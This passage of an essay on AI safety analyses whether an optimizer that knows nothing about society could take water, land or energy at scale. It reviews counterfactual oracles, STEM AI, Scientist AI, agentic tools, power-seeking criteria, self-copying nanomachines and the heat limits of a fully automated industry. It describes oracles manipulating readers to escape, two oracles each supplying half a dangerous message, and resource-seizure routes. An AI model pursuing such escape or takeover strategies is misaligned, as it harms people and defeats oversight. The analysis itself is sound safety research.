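The engine prints the evaporative design. Rain adds 60,000 cubic metres a day to the aquifer under the site, and the nearby town and farms pump out 30,000. With the plant running, total use is 78,000, which is 18,000 more than the rain replaces. If the aquifer holds 50 million usable cubic metres, it runs dry in about seven and a half years. The hybrid plant would have brought total use to only 42,000.

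If water had a price of p dollars per cubic metre, the thirty-year costs in millions of dollars would be about

- 2,000 + 526p for evaporative cooling,
- 2,050 + 131p for hybrid cooling,
- 2,150 for dry cooling.

Hybrid cooling becomes the cheapest option at a price of about 13 cents, and dry cooling at about 76 cents. Any price above 13 cents would have saved the wells, with a design that costs 2.5 percent more to build and run.

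The desk engine has no plan to get this water and would not respond if the town blocked the pumps. That makes the damage easier to prevent than deliberate seizure, since an official can compare the total demand of 78,000 with the 60,000 that rain supplies and reject the design. But if an automated contractor builds straight from the file, nobody makes the comparison. The mistake may empty 200 aquifers if 200 regions order the same design.

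The field engine's design might be better or worse for the town. The plant needs the aquifer too, so a score that covers thirty years of real operation favors designs that secure the plant's water supply. The engine might choose hybrid cooling, which also saves the town's wells. Or it might specify wells deeper than the town's, so that the town runs out of water first.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would have to prove a device safe enough in the world, with the proofs checked by methods other than AI. The proof would have to rest on a model of the world, which for this plant would need to include the aquifer. Somebody would also have to list the town's wells among the requirements, because a proof covers only the harms it addresses.

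### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is superintelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead its readers to release it, and that being free would bring it the highest possible reward.

Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Once it has answered, a random process decides whether to erase the answer. If the answer survives, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read it. If the process erases the answer, an automated system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the oracle's accuracy. The reward is

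R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. The scoring rule S could be −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o is the expected value of F. Manipulating readers earns nothing, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. An oracle that forecasts the region's demand for power would then have no use for an empty region.

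In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company made 70 percent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for published ones, because a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

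The oracle also learns only from erased answers. If the process erases one answer in a hundred, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so its users receive every answer.

Designs are a harder problem than forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Scoring a plant design this way would require machines to build the plant without anyone reading the drawings. The design would then affect the world in exactly the cases that carry a reward, which gives the oracle the same incentive as the field engine. A simulator could score the design instead, but then the oracle is a desk engine and the erasures serve no purpose.

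Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal limits the oracle to a short list of answers. Its reward still depends on what happens after people read the answer, so the answer can still affect the reward by changing the world, and safety depends on the list containing no answer that would free the oracle. Five bits are enough to choose among 32 sites for the plant, but far too few to encode a set of drawings. Asking two oracles for five bits each gives 1,024 possible answers, but if nobody can check the first half before requesting the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The list also doesn't protect the valley if it includes the valley as a possible site.

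### Training on science alone

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to make sure it considers nothing outside those subjects. Kumar and Garrabrant had argued that such a system would be less able to trick people.

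Hubinger didn't think restricting the subject matter would be enough, because a model that considers only engineering could still create another model that considers more. For instance, the power plant's drawings might include a controller that learns from every sensor on the site, and the sensors would record people. He suggested either preventing the system from containing its own optimizers or ensuring that they are all short-sighted. He also thought it likely that the best possible STEM AIs would have instrumental goals that put them in conflict with people, so the proposal depends on methods that stop such systems from emerging in training. Everitt and colleagues' criterion cannot rule out this danger, because it describes a system that is optimal for its stated utility, and training may produce a system with other goals.

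The proposal's usefulness is also in doubt. Hubinger thought that solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic benefits, and that this advantage might pay for work on making other kinds of AI safe. But a STEM AI could not do that work itself, because the work requires thinking about people. It might therefore give the world much more powerful technology, including the means to build more dangerous AI, without any progress on controlling that AI. Builders following a nanotechnology design could also use a great deal of matter and energy.

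Kumar and Garrabrant favoured more research of this kind, but they had doubts beyond the difficulty of specifying tasks. Copying aspects of human thought may be the best way to perform well, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Since then, AlphaFold has excelled at its task without any model of society, but the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was a general language model that had learned from human writing. A model trained only on mathematics would have lacked much of that knowledge.

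### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would know a great deal about people but have no goals concerning them. One component would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers want it to speed up scientific research, check what AI agents propose to do, and help people build more intelligent systems safely. Lead author Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

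Even a pure predictor can have a reason to change the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and predicts that Brazil will lose. He can make the prediction accurate by playing badly. In a causal diagram, a path runs from his prediction, through the match, to his accuracy.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) remove this path from training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used each version's answers. The developers may add later events to the data only for a new training run. The dataset also records most human writing as a claim that somebody made, so the predictor learns to explain people's goals instead of adopting them.

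The central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training error and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the factor by which training could raise that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R and C are small but do not prove it. Their main reason for thinking R is small is that serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which a predictor is unlikely to give by accident.

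The power plant could deplete the aquifer even if all the predictor's answers were true. An honest predictor would report that evaporative cooling costs the least when water is free. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Their design does include a guardrail that could help. Before releasing an answer, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of listed harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the list includes towns losing their water, and the predictor has information about the aquifer, the guardrail would block the evaporative design. A STEM AI could predict that the water level would fall, but not how that would affect the town.

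LawZero accepts that this kind of training "does not thereby produce a saint". The predictor has information about people but is indifferent to them, and any protection they get comes from the list of harms and the threshold for blocking an answer.

Progress since 2025 has been mostly theoretical. In March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues described agency in *The Scientist AI* as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and aimed to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The safety argument, which followed in July, states what the system for labelling human claims must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions and is now researching extensions that can act. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working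 products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that designs like this one differ significantly from how leading models are usually trained. A company that adopted such a design would have to give up methods that already work for one that nobody has shown to work at scale. Using it as a guardrail would require fewer changes, because companies could keep their own models, but those models would still be agents.

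### Agents with tools

By late 2026, most of the text that AI models processed on at least one large platform came from agents, which call a model repeatedly and use tools to finish one task. The platform, OpenRouter, passes developers' requests to many companies' models and classifies its customers' accounts by how they behave. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agentic accounts sent 79 percent of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19 percent the previous December.

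This figure probably makes using models just for answers look rarer than it is. *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenRouter handles roughly 1 percent of the world's AI use, by its co-founder's estimate. OpenRouter infers which accounts are agents from signals such as the time between requests. Nearly 70 percent of the tokens in an average agent request are stored text that the model rereads. The article equates one agent task with a hundred chats. If that ratio were exact, and the other 21 percent of tokens all came from chats, agents would account for less than 4 percent of tasks.

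Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it. Codex can inspect files and execute commands, so its output can change a computer without anyone reading it first.

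Ordinary chatbots may not satisfy the criterion either. Developers commonly train them on human ratings, so an answer affects the reward through the rater's opinion. Such a chatbot can only write text, but its training gives it an incentive to influence the person reading. It would have an incentive to acquire land only if land affected the ratings.

The limit holds best for specialized tools, such as a protein predictor or a design engine that gets its score from a simulator. But if an agent uses the design engine to find the cheapest plant and then orders the pumps, the order may go through before any official has added up the total demand on the aquifer, even though the engine itself still has no incentive to take water.

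## How much an optimizer must know about society to take resources on a large scale

An optimizer with a reason to take water, land or fuel could get them through the economy, using money, contracts and permits, or fraud. It could instead use machines that dig, build and make more machines. A system ignorant of people should find the machines much easier, because using them may depend only on physics and engineering, while the economic route depends on what people will agree to.

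In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives three conditions for the kind of AI he thinks could take power from humanity. The AI must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as engineering, science, strategy or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans using a model of the world. It must also have "strategic awareness", meaning that its model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment.

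The power system that models terrain and machinery but not people could meet the first two conditions, since engineering alone might satisfy the first. It would meet only half of the third, because it models the effects of controlling a river but not those of controlling a government.

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. An optimizer that had digging machines but was ignorant of society would fall somewhere in between. It would clear a blocked canal, but it could not work out who had blocked it or where they would go next.

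### Buying a valley without knowing that anyone lives there

A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post thought that this sort of ignorance would severely limit what an AI could do. The commenter was considering whether well-meaning developers could use such an AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. Because the AI could not consider how society would respond to its actions, the developers seemed to be restricted to plans that people had devised themselves, with the AI supplying one narrow ability, such as a powerful new technology. The commenter had little more than intuition to support this and was asking whether an ignorant AI would be useful, but the same limit would apply to the harm it could do on its own initiative.

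Suppose the power system is trying to buy the valley and has a register of every land sale in the region, with areas and prices but no names. Past buyers never took more than 5 percent of a valley, and each extra 1 percent raised the price of the next by 2 percent. If the system extends this trend, it predicts that the last 1 percent will sell for about seven times the price of the first, and that the whole valley will cost about three times its present market value. The reservoir requires every plot, but the register includes only owners who agreed to sell, so it would not show if one family in twenty would refuse to leave at any price.

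Economic data can reveal a lot about a society. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, built a simulator that forecasts a country's growth for the following year from a single table of what 64 industries buy from one another, plus the size of the workforce and a normal rate of unemployment. In five ordinary years, its forecasts for Austria were off by an average of 0.42 percentage points, about as accurate as the best professional forecaster's. Over all nine years tested, the average error was 1.22 points, which is the fairer figure because a forecaster can't know beforehand which years will be ordinary. For Germany, the simulator overestimated growth by 3.7 points, which Jaraiz attributes to the country's dependence on exports.

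Jaraiz's simulator includes about 2,000 workers who look for jobs, buy goods, and start firms when they detect unmet demand. Each worker is little more than a few rules, such as adjusting its asking wage by half a percent a month. A learning system might develop similar rules on its own and model workers only as sources of labour that respond to prices, without including the facts that they can drown or go to court.

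Such a model would be least reliable when the system did something new. Jaraiz's simulator, using the 2019 table, predicted ordinary growth for 2020 because nothing in the table pointed to a pandemic. When Jaraiz added the pandemic by hand, the simulated economy shrank by 4.6 percent; the actual fall was 6.6 percent. Trade tables can therefore help predict how a disturbance spreads without helping predict the disturbance itself. A machine buying up whole valleys would be a kind of disturbance that had never appeared in its data.

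Records of failed projects would help the system more than records of sales. If building work, like the sabotaged pumps, tended to fail near concrete, the system could allow for delays there as it does for frost. But objectors, unlike frost, would follow a canal to its new route. To predict that, the system would need a variable for what the objectors are trying to achieve, which means it would have begun to model people. An ignorant system that persists with the economic route is therefore likely either to fail or to learn about people.

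An optimizer could also rely on what people know. In the running example, the system's owner is a government, which can force landowners to sell. The system only has to print a list of plots, and officials and lawyers will acquire them, much as they do for human engineers. Its ignorance of society would then limit it only when its goal required something its owner did not want.

### Microbes that changed the air

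Cyanobacteria transformed the planet's atmosphere without knowing anything about the organisms they harmed. These microbes live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, and give off oxygen. For a long time, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes absorbed the oxygen about as fast as the microbes produced it. Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air. Most life at the time had evolved without oxygen, which damages cells that have no defence against it. Many kinds of microbe probably died out or survived only in mud and other places that oxygen didn't reach, although nobody knows how many, because microbes leave few fossils. The oxygen also reacted with methane, a greenhouse gas, which may have helped cause a severe ice age.

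Natural selection, the optimizer in this case, had produced cyanobacteria that could split water using sunlight, releasing oxygen as waste. That ability was all they needed, because each cell could use it to make more cells from materials available nearly everywhere.

The spread of oxygen is good evidence that an organism or machine can ruin the environment of others without any model of them, but weaker evidence about what such a machine could do to people. Oxygen probably took many millions of years to spread, and none of the organisms it harmed could notice what was happening and try to stop it. People could, and they would have plenty of time to do so if a machine spread that slowly.

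### Machines that eat the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast microscopic robots could spread if they took living things apart and used the carbon to build more robots. He described biomass as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy", whereas rock contains very little usable energy. The robots would need a detailed model of chemistry, or at least a design made by somebody who had one, but they would not have to distinguish people from plants.

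The smallest robot that Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slows the robots down, their total mass after t seconds is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first robot, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and τ is the copying time. The carbon in the biosphere would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of robots. That is 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is about 76, so the robots would use up the biosphere in 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds. This formula assumes that every part of a new robot starts work as soon as it is finished. If each robot had to be complete before it could help, the population would have to double 109 times, which would take about three hours.

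The robots also have to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second from a single starting point, they would need about a month to reach the other side of the world. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would reduce this to six hours, but somebody or something would have to carry them there. A shortage of sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because the robot designs that Freitas examined use far more of it than living things or rocks contain.

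Heat is a much stricter limit. Freitas assumed that the robots would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, or up to 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. Spread evenly over 7,600 seconds, this would be nearly 400 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and the robots would burn the biomass before they could use it. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months. Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would notice in time to deploy defences, because faster robots would be hotter and easier to detect.

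His own figures make this less reassuring. In one of his examples, the robots let the Earth's average temperature rise to 27°C, and heat begins to limit their growth once their total mass reaches 50 million tonnes. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. By the formula above, though, a single robot could multiply to 50 million tonnes in less than two hours if it had a good enough way to spread. The heat would give people months of warning, but only once the robots had spread almost everywhere.

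An optimizer that knew nothing about society would be easier for people to detect and stop. Freitas noted that robots could best avoid detection by growing slowly and staying cool. A system that didn't know anyone was watching would have no reason to hide, and would slow down only as much as it needed to keep its feedstock from burning. It also could not prepare for the countermeasures Freitas describes, such as fleets of defensive robots that filter the air.

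Freitas thought that self-copying machines able to digest every kind of living matter were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because designing one would take a long and deliberate effort. He made an exception for experiments in artificial life, which might use the kind of evolutionary search that produced Layzell's radio. But a capable optimizer could supply the design effort without anyone intending the result. If a self-copying machine were the most efficient way to reach its target, its search could find a design for one, just as it might find a design for a dam.

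Drexler, who had warned about runaway replicators in the 1980s, later thought the fear had become a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines. A factory can make the parts for a second factory while relying on outside power and purified chemicals, and none of its products has to be able to live on grass. Drexler accepted that physics allows runaway replicators but said that nobody could build one with the tools of the time. The 2004 argument is a good reason to expect that manufacturers won't build replicators. It is less reassuring about an indifferent optimizer whose suppliers have cut it off, because that optimizer would gain from machines that can feed themselves.

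### How far industry is from running without people

Factories already make parts for other factories, but they need people at nearly every stage. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a "self-sufficient" AI population as the milestone for when people would no longer be needed. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, mines and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

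Cotra is interested in the milestone because of its connection with extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they could manage alone would also be killing themselves, so they would have a reason to wait, but only if they knew they depended on people. A system ignorant of people might flood the valley where the power system's technicians live, leaving no one to repair the turbines. A lack of self-sufficiency would limit how long such a system could continue, but would not stop it from doing great harm first.

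In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He started with US government tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own. He then used a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the highest rate at which all of these industries could expand together. He found that the economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Other estimates that assume full automation are similar.

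An economy that builds robot workers and reinvests all its output can grow much faster than economies do today. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a one-product economy has machinery worth 100, which produces 80 a year, and 12 of the machinery wears out. If people consume four fifths of the output, only 16 is left to invest, so the stock grows by 4 a year and takes about 17 years to double. If the economy reinvests everything, the stock grows by 68 and doubles in about a year. This growth depends on robots because most of the extra machinery would otherwise stand idle for lack of workers.

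This calculation does not require a concept of a person. Once the tables are complete, a planner could find the fastest-growing mix of steel, machine tools and power stations by treating labour as one more input. However, Binder assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work, and he has not shown that a system could learn all of that work without learning about people. His account of the early years also depends on society. Investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and more people may take factory jobs for a while. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The physical route would begin as an economic one, because people now own nearly all the equipment it needs.

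A system could avoid this by starting with very little. Suppose an automated compound covers one hectare and doubles in size every year. It would take about 23 years to cover 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. If it doubled every week, it would take about 23 weeks. People could stop the slower compound in many ways, and for most of the 23 years it would be small enough to fence off.

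Robot production is growing from a small base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. But these robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, but their production doubles only every eight years.

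Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people would run the factories and leave out robots building robots, which could make later growth faster.

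These numbers are not far from what self-sufficiency might require, if the robots were good enough. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If 20 million people each worked 2,000 hours a year, and all their work was physical, a robot that ran for 8,000 hours a year could replace four of them, so five million robots would be enough. It is difficult to make a robot that can do the work and keep running.

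In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagreed mainly about this difficulty. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate was 50 years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands, and he points out that a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is a poor replacement for a person. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing machines more useful.

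Lee also argued that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replied that companies have a strong motive to train AI on these skills, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Both replies are reasonable, but the ways of learning they describe make it harder for the system to stay ignorant of people. An AI that learns from technicians would see a lot of human behaviour, while one that learns only from the machines would have to repeat much of the technicians' trial and error.

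Tasks that resist automation may slow growth too. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth. A factory that can make a million engines but only a thousand gearboxes can ship only a thousand cars. Binder answers that people released from other work can do the remaining tasks. If only one task in 20 needs a person, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. That may work for a society that wants the growth, but an optimizer taking resources against people's wishes would be in a much weaker position, because those workers could stop it by refusing to work.

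### When ignorance would stop being a barrier

An ignorant system might treat everything people did to it as wear and tear. In the one-product economy, machinery grows by 80 percent a year and loses 12 percent to wear. If people destroy machinery at a rate a, the net growth rate is

g = 0.80 − 0.12 − a

and the system keeps growing as long as a is below 0.68. It could respond to the losses by burying its cables or keeping more spares, without asking what caused them. For machines that doubled every 1,000 seconds, people would have to destroy half of them every 17 minutes just to keep the number steady.

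This policy doesn't account for people choosing their targets. If all the system's robots depend on reducers from three plants, people can destroy only those three plants. The value of a would be tiny, but growth would stop as soon as the spare reducers ran out. A system that understood sabotage would have guarded the plants instead of spreading its protection too thinly, as a system that had planned for random breakdowns would.

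An optimizer's ignorance of society protects people best when production depends on a few vulnerable sites, as it does now. A cyanobacterium has no such site, because each cell contains everything it needs to make another, and Freitas's robots would be similar. An industry of ordinary robots could come close to this if a small cluster of buildings could turn local rock and sunlight into another cluster, including its chips and bearings. No industry is close to doing so today. The AI running the industry would also need enough engineering skill to repair faults it had never met, and the clusters would have to multiply faster than people could find and destroy them. If all these conditions were met, the AI could take resources on a large scale without any model of society.

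Cotra thinks that small self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, might make AI self-sufficient before humanoid robots do. In her account, superintelligent systems would first direct people and robots in laboratory research. An AI that knew nothing about people could not recruit these helpers, or the person who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's scenario. But it might not need to if its owners asked for self-copying machines and built them from its designs.

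## Why lost habitat is a greater danger than the atoms in human bodies

Human bodies would be a very small stock of material for machines that spread in this way, although Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms suggests that people would die because the machines had a use for their bodies. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon living things contain. The total is about 550 gigatonnes (billion tonnes), of which plants account for 450. People account for 0.06, or about one part in 9,000, which is roughly as much as termites. Industry burns around 10 gigatonnes of fossil carbon a year, so it burns as much carbon as all human bodies contain about every two days.

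### Bodies as fuel

The energy in human bodies is just as modest. A paper on population genetics, *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, gives the conversion that Bar-On and colleagues used: a body is 70 percent water, and half of the rest is carbon. By that rule, humanity weighs 400 million tonnes, or about 50 kilograms a head with children included, and 120 million tonnes of it is dry matter. Suppose that each kilogram of dry matter releases 35 million joules when it burns, which is generous because pure fat releases only slightly more. The total is then

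1.2 × 10¹¹ kg × 3.5 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ J

Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so it delivers this much energy in about 25 seconds.

A cruder method gives nearly the same answer. The energy stored in living matter on land equals roughly ten days of the sunlight that falls there, based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's estimate of about 10⁷ joules per square metre per day. The human share, one part in 9,000, equals a minute and a half of sunlight on land, or just under half a minute of sunlight on the whole planet.

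An average human body holds as much energy as 15 litres of petrol. If the valley in the running example had 10,000 residents, their bodies could supply the government's gigawatt for less than an hour and a half, even with no losses, while the valley's river could supply it for thirty years.

An optimizer that gives people no weight would harvest their bodies for even a small net gain, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved. But people are scattered over the planet and would run away or fight back, so collecting each person would probably take more energy than 15 litres of petrol contain. The exception is a machine that feeds on living matter, such as the robots Freitas described, which would consume people along with other organisms.

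Land would provide an optimizer with far more energy than human bodies would. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre per day, that area receives nearly 40 times as much energy each day as a person's body contains. An optimizer seeking energy therefore has a much stronger reason to take the cropland than the body, but the person would starve without the cropland. The same applies to the rest of the biosphere. An optimizer could burn a forest once, releasing as much energy as the ground receives from ten days of sunlight, but over thirty years the cleared ground would receive about 1,100 times that amount.

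### What people cannot do without

People need food, fresh water, oxygen, light for their crops and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An expanding industry would threaten some of these sooner than others.

Oxygen is the safest part of the human habitat. Burning every living thing on Earth would use up about 1,500 gigatonnes of it, and the air contains over a million gigatonnes. The loss would be about 0.1 percent, too little to affect breathing. The same fire would raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about 60 percent, until the sea absorbed some of it, so the change in climate would be a greater danger than the loss of oxygen.

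Farmland and water are much easier to lose. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the world's crops hold about 10 gigatonnes of carbon, some 170 times as much as human bodies contain. Most countries store only enough food for months. People without water die within days, and a single badly designed power plant could empty a town's aquifer. These losses would begin locally, so people could move or bring in supplies while the rest of the world still functioned, but they could not move away from a change in the temperature of the whole planet.

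### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that industry uses, whether from coal or a reactor, ends up as heat. So an economy with no carbon emissions would still warm the planet if it grew large enough. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) estimated how long a technological species on an Earth-like planet could keep increasing its energy use before the heat made the planet uninhabitable.

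Their calculation balances the energy the surface gains against the energy it loses. Sunlight arrives above the atmosphere at S = 1,360 watts per square metre, and the planet reflects a share A of it, about 0.3. The Earth catches light as a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large, so it absorbs S(1 − A)/4, or about 238 watts per square metre on average. The surface sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds Q watts per square metre, the surface warms until it sheds that too, and the rise is

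ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the starting temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15°C.

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added contribute almost 70 times as much. But a thousandfold rise in energy use would bring the heat to 40 watts per square metre and the warming to about 11 degrees. A further tenfold rise would bring the warming to about 81 degrees and the average surface temperature to 95°C, close to the boiling point of water.

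Balbi and Lingam took three danger points from other research. A rapid rise of about 6 degrees might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12 degrees, heat and humidity could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At around 42 degrees, the planet could start losing its water to space. By their formula, these correspond to about 510, 1,050 and 4,300 times today's energy use. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches n times its present level after

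t = ln(n) / ln(1 + g)

years, which gives the following times:

| Growth in energy use | 6 degrees | 12 degrees | 42 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 315 years | 352 years | 423 years |
| 10 percent a year | 65 years | 73 years | 88 years |
| 30 percent a year | 24 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| Doubling every year | 9 years | 10 years | 12 years |

Two percent is roughly the average since the industrial revolution began. Doubling every year is about what Binder calculated for the output of a fully automated economy. But he expected electricity generation to grow more slowly at first, which would add some years to the last row.

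The formula gives the whole planet one temperature, keeps the reflected share of sunlight fixed, and leaves out the extra water vapour that a warmer sea would put into the air. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, it gave a warming of 0.36 degrees where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54, so it may be somewhat too low. On the other hand, it ignores the few years that the upper layer of the sea takes to warm. This delay hardly matters in the first row of the table but matters a good deal in the last. Even a large error in the heat itself would not change the last row much. If only a tenth of the energy turned into heat on Earth, the dates in that row would move by just over three years.

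The most doubtful assumption behind the formula and the table is that the energy comes from sources that would otherwise stay stored, such as coal or nuclear fuel. At a thousand times today's energy use, industry would exhaust the known reserves of coal, oil and gas in about a month. Without nuclear fusion or a comparable source, the optimizer would therefore have to rely on sunlight, and waste heat could not become the main danger.

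Solar panels add less heat than reactors, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. According to Balbi and Lingam's equations, perfectly efficient black panels would add only 30 percent as much heat as reactors of the same power, though real panels would add more. But panels take up land. About 180 watts of sunlight reach an average square metre of the Earth's surface, and a panel that converts a fifth of this supplies 36 watts. A hundredfold rise in energy use would require panels covering a ninth of the Earth's surface, equal to nearly two fifths of its land. With reactors, the same rise would warm the planet by only 1.2 degrees. An industry that ran on ground-based solar power would therefore take people's farmland long before it made the planet too hot for them.

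An optimizer with fusion would have little reason of its own to stop at a temperature that people can survive. Hotter surroundings do make power stations less efficient, because the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

η = 1 − T_C / T_H

where T_H is the temperature of its hot side and T_C that of its surroundings, both in kelvin. For steam at 800 kelvin, a warming of 12 degrees reduces this limit from 64 to 62.5 percent. So a change that might kill most of humanity would lower the station's best possible output by about 2 percent. An optimizer that gave people no weight would accept this loss if building more stations gained it more than 2 percent. It might also cool the planet with mirrors in orbit. To cancel 40 watts of waste heat per square metre, they would have to keep out about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, and crops would have to grow in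 what was left.

### Moving industry into space

Balbi and Lingam describe how industry could avoid the heat limit by moving off the Earth. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has about 80 million times the Earth's surface area, so machines spread over it could shed enormous amounts of heat without warming the Earth. They could also use far more sunlight than reaches the Earth. But the Earth lies outside that sphere, so the machines could block its sunlight.

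In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how fast an automated industry could surround the Sun with solar collectors. They wanted to show that an advanced civilization could easily spread to other galaxies, since about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch the probes. In their scenario, machines mine Mercury for raw material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using a tenth of their energy to throw material into space. Half of that material is suitable for collectors, which take five years to make and place in orbit. The finished collectors send a third of the energy they catch back to Mercury to power more mining.

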